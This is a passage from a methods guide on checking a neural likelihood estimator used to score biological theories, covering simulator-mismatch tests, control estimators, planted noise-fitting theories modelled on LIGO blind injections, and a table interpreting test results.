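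*Simulation-Based Inference* suggests looking for such a gap by plotting the real data against the simulated data, or by training a network on the simulated data alone and checking whether it assigns the real data an exceptionally low probability. Schmitt and colleagues train a network to compress simulated data into summaries with a known distribution, then look for real data whose summaries don't fit that distribution. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several estimators and treat disagreement between them on real data as a possible warning.

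Looking for unusual single experiments would not reveal the wrong incubator rate, because the simulator can produce every experiment that the laboratory sees. Only the frequencies are wrong, so the laboratory has to compare many experiments at once. It can use the 320 experiments outside the validation set, whose 8,000 records carry about as much information as 976 independent ones. The difference between 62.5 and 70 per cent would then be about five standard errors.

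A mismatch can have several causes. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that a failed predictive check can mean either a wrong model or poor inference. In the laboratory, the theory may also be wrong. If the estimator passes its tests on simulated records and every theory's prediction misses the real survival rate by a similar amount, the simulator is the most likely cause. If only some predictions miss it, the theories behind them are more likely to be wrong.

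### An acceptance procedure

The laboratory can combine these tests into a procedure for accepting a theory. It should first run the tests that don't need the validation set (the exact calculations and the comparison of simulated with real experiments), while it can still retrain the estimator without using validation results. The custodian should write down the pass marks before running the remaining tests together.

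The custodian picks a few theories in advance and compares the estimator's average log score on its training records with its score on the validation records. A higher training score means the estimator has memorised some of the training outcomes. Such memorisation is common and does no harm if the laboratory ignores the training score. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the estimator may have memorised both sets or neither. The laboratory can find out which by scoring the estimator on a third group of experiments, run after the developer fixed its weights, if that group is large enough.

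The laboratory can score the chosen theories with a control estimator, which should have separate training data and, if possible, a different base model. A lower score from the control proves little on its own, because the drug-design experiments found large disagreements even on molecules that no search had optimised. The laboratory therefore has to measure first how much the two estimators normally disagree. It can take several hundred theories that nobody has optimised, score them with both estimators on experiments that neither was trained on, and record how the gap changes as the main estimator's score rises.

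The control can reveal only errors that it doesn't share. Suppose all of the main estimator's errors recur on new records, so that the best of 1,000 theories scores 0.32 nats per record too high. If the control's errors are equally large, ρ becomes the correlation between the two estimators' errors:

| Correlation between the estimators' errors | Expected drop with the control (nats per record) | Excess that remains |
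|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Two estimators that agree closely may therefore both be right, or they may share nearly all their errors. The middle rows use the correlations Hossain and colleagues found for judges. These are only a rough guide because they describe errors on single answers, not average errors on theories. The laboratory can measure the right correlation on its simple theories, where it knows the exact likelihoods and can calculate both estimators' errors. It should also check that the control is accurate, because an estimator that produced random numbers would also have independent errors.

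### Planted theories

The last test is a proposal, not an established method. The custodian adds to the list theories that fit only the noise in the training set, then sees whether the check rejects them.

The search for gravitational waves offers a precedent. The LIGO observatory detects these waves by measuring tiny movements of mirrors, and staff test the system by moving a mirror to imitate a wave (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*). In earlier runs, some of these tests were blind injections, known only to a small team. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the analysts didn't know whether any had been made.

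The best-known blind injection, the “Big Dog” of September 2010, imitated a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, managers revealed that it was fake only after the collaboration had approved a paper announcing the discovery. The analysts had passed the test by finding the signal. Planted theories instead test for the mistake of accepting something that isn't there.

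The custodian could make one as follows:

1. Before the estimator's training, give each of the 320 training experiments a meaningless batch code from 1 to 160, so that every code covers two experiments. Draw codes for the validation experiments from the same list.
2. Calculate the survival rate for each code in the training experiments.
3. Write a theory that attributes these rates to real differences between batches of growth medium.
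4. Put it among the genuine theories in the same format, and record privately which one it is.

The planted theory is certainly false, because the custodian drew the codes at random, but it will still fit the training data well. If incubators run warm 20 per cent of the time, about a third of the codes will cover one warm experiment and one normal one, with a survival rate near 0.55. Most of the other codes will have a rate near 0.8. A plain theory would give every culture a survival probability of 0.7. The planted theory beats it by about 0.05 nats per record on the training experiments and loses to it by about 0.05 on new ones. With 80 validation experiments, that loss is about 2.7 standard errors, so a direct check that requires a theory to beat the plain one will almost always reject the planted theory.

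For an estimator-scored check, the custodian leaves out the rates and describes only which batches are supposed to protect cells. If this version passes, the validation outcomes may have leaked, or the estimator may be predicting from what it learned about cultures, regardless of the theory. Scoring an absurd theory, such as one in which the compound kills every cell, helps distinguish these explanations. If the absurd theory scores as well as the others, the estimator's predictions don't depend on the theory.

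One planted theory could pass or fail by luck, so the custodian should use several, each with its own random codes. Even if 20 independent planted theories all fail, the true pass rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The test also covers only theories that fit noise, so it can miss a simulator fault that favours a genuine theory but not a planted one.

The custodian must keep a permanent record of every planted theory. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed old LIGO data and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong only about once in a billion years. They had excluded every documented injection, but the signal turned out to be an injection missing from the public list. They eventually found it in the log of signals sent to one of the mirrors.

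### What each result means

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is wrong on simple theories with known answers | The network is too small or poorly trained | Improve it before opening the validation set |
| Every theory misses the real survival rate by a similar amount | The simulator is wrong | Correct it without using validation data, simulate again and retrain |
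| The training score is well above the validation score | The estimator memorised training outcomes | Ignore the training score and rank theories by cross-fitting |
| Training and validation scores are equal, and both are well above the score on new experiments | The validation set leaked, or conditions changed | Check the provenance records and search for copies; if there was a leak, retire the affected experiments |
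| The control score drops by no more than the ordinary amount | There is no sign of errors peculiar to the main estimator | Continue, but allow for shared errors |
| The control score drops by much more | The theory probably owes its score to the main estimator's errors | Do not accept it; run new experiments where the two estimators disagree most |
| Planted theories pass and the absurd one fails | The check rewards fitted noise, perhaps because of a leak | Suspend all acceptances and look for the leak |
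| The absurd theory passes | The estimator ignores the theories | Accept theories only by direct check |

A theory that passes every test may still depend on an error that both estimators share. To look for such an error, the laboratory can choose conditions simple enough that someone can work out the theory's prediction by hand, such as an incubator held at a known temperature. It then writes down the prediction, runs the experiment and scores the result without any estimator.
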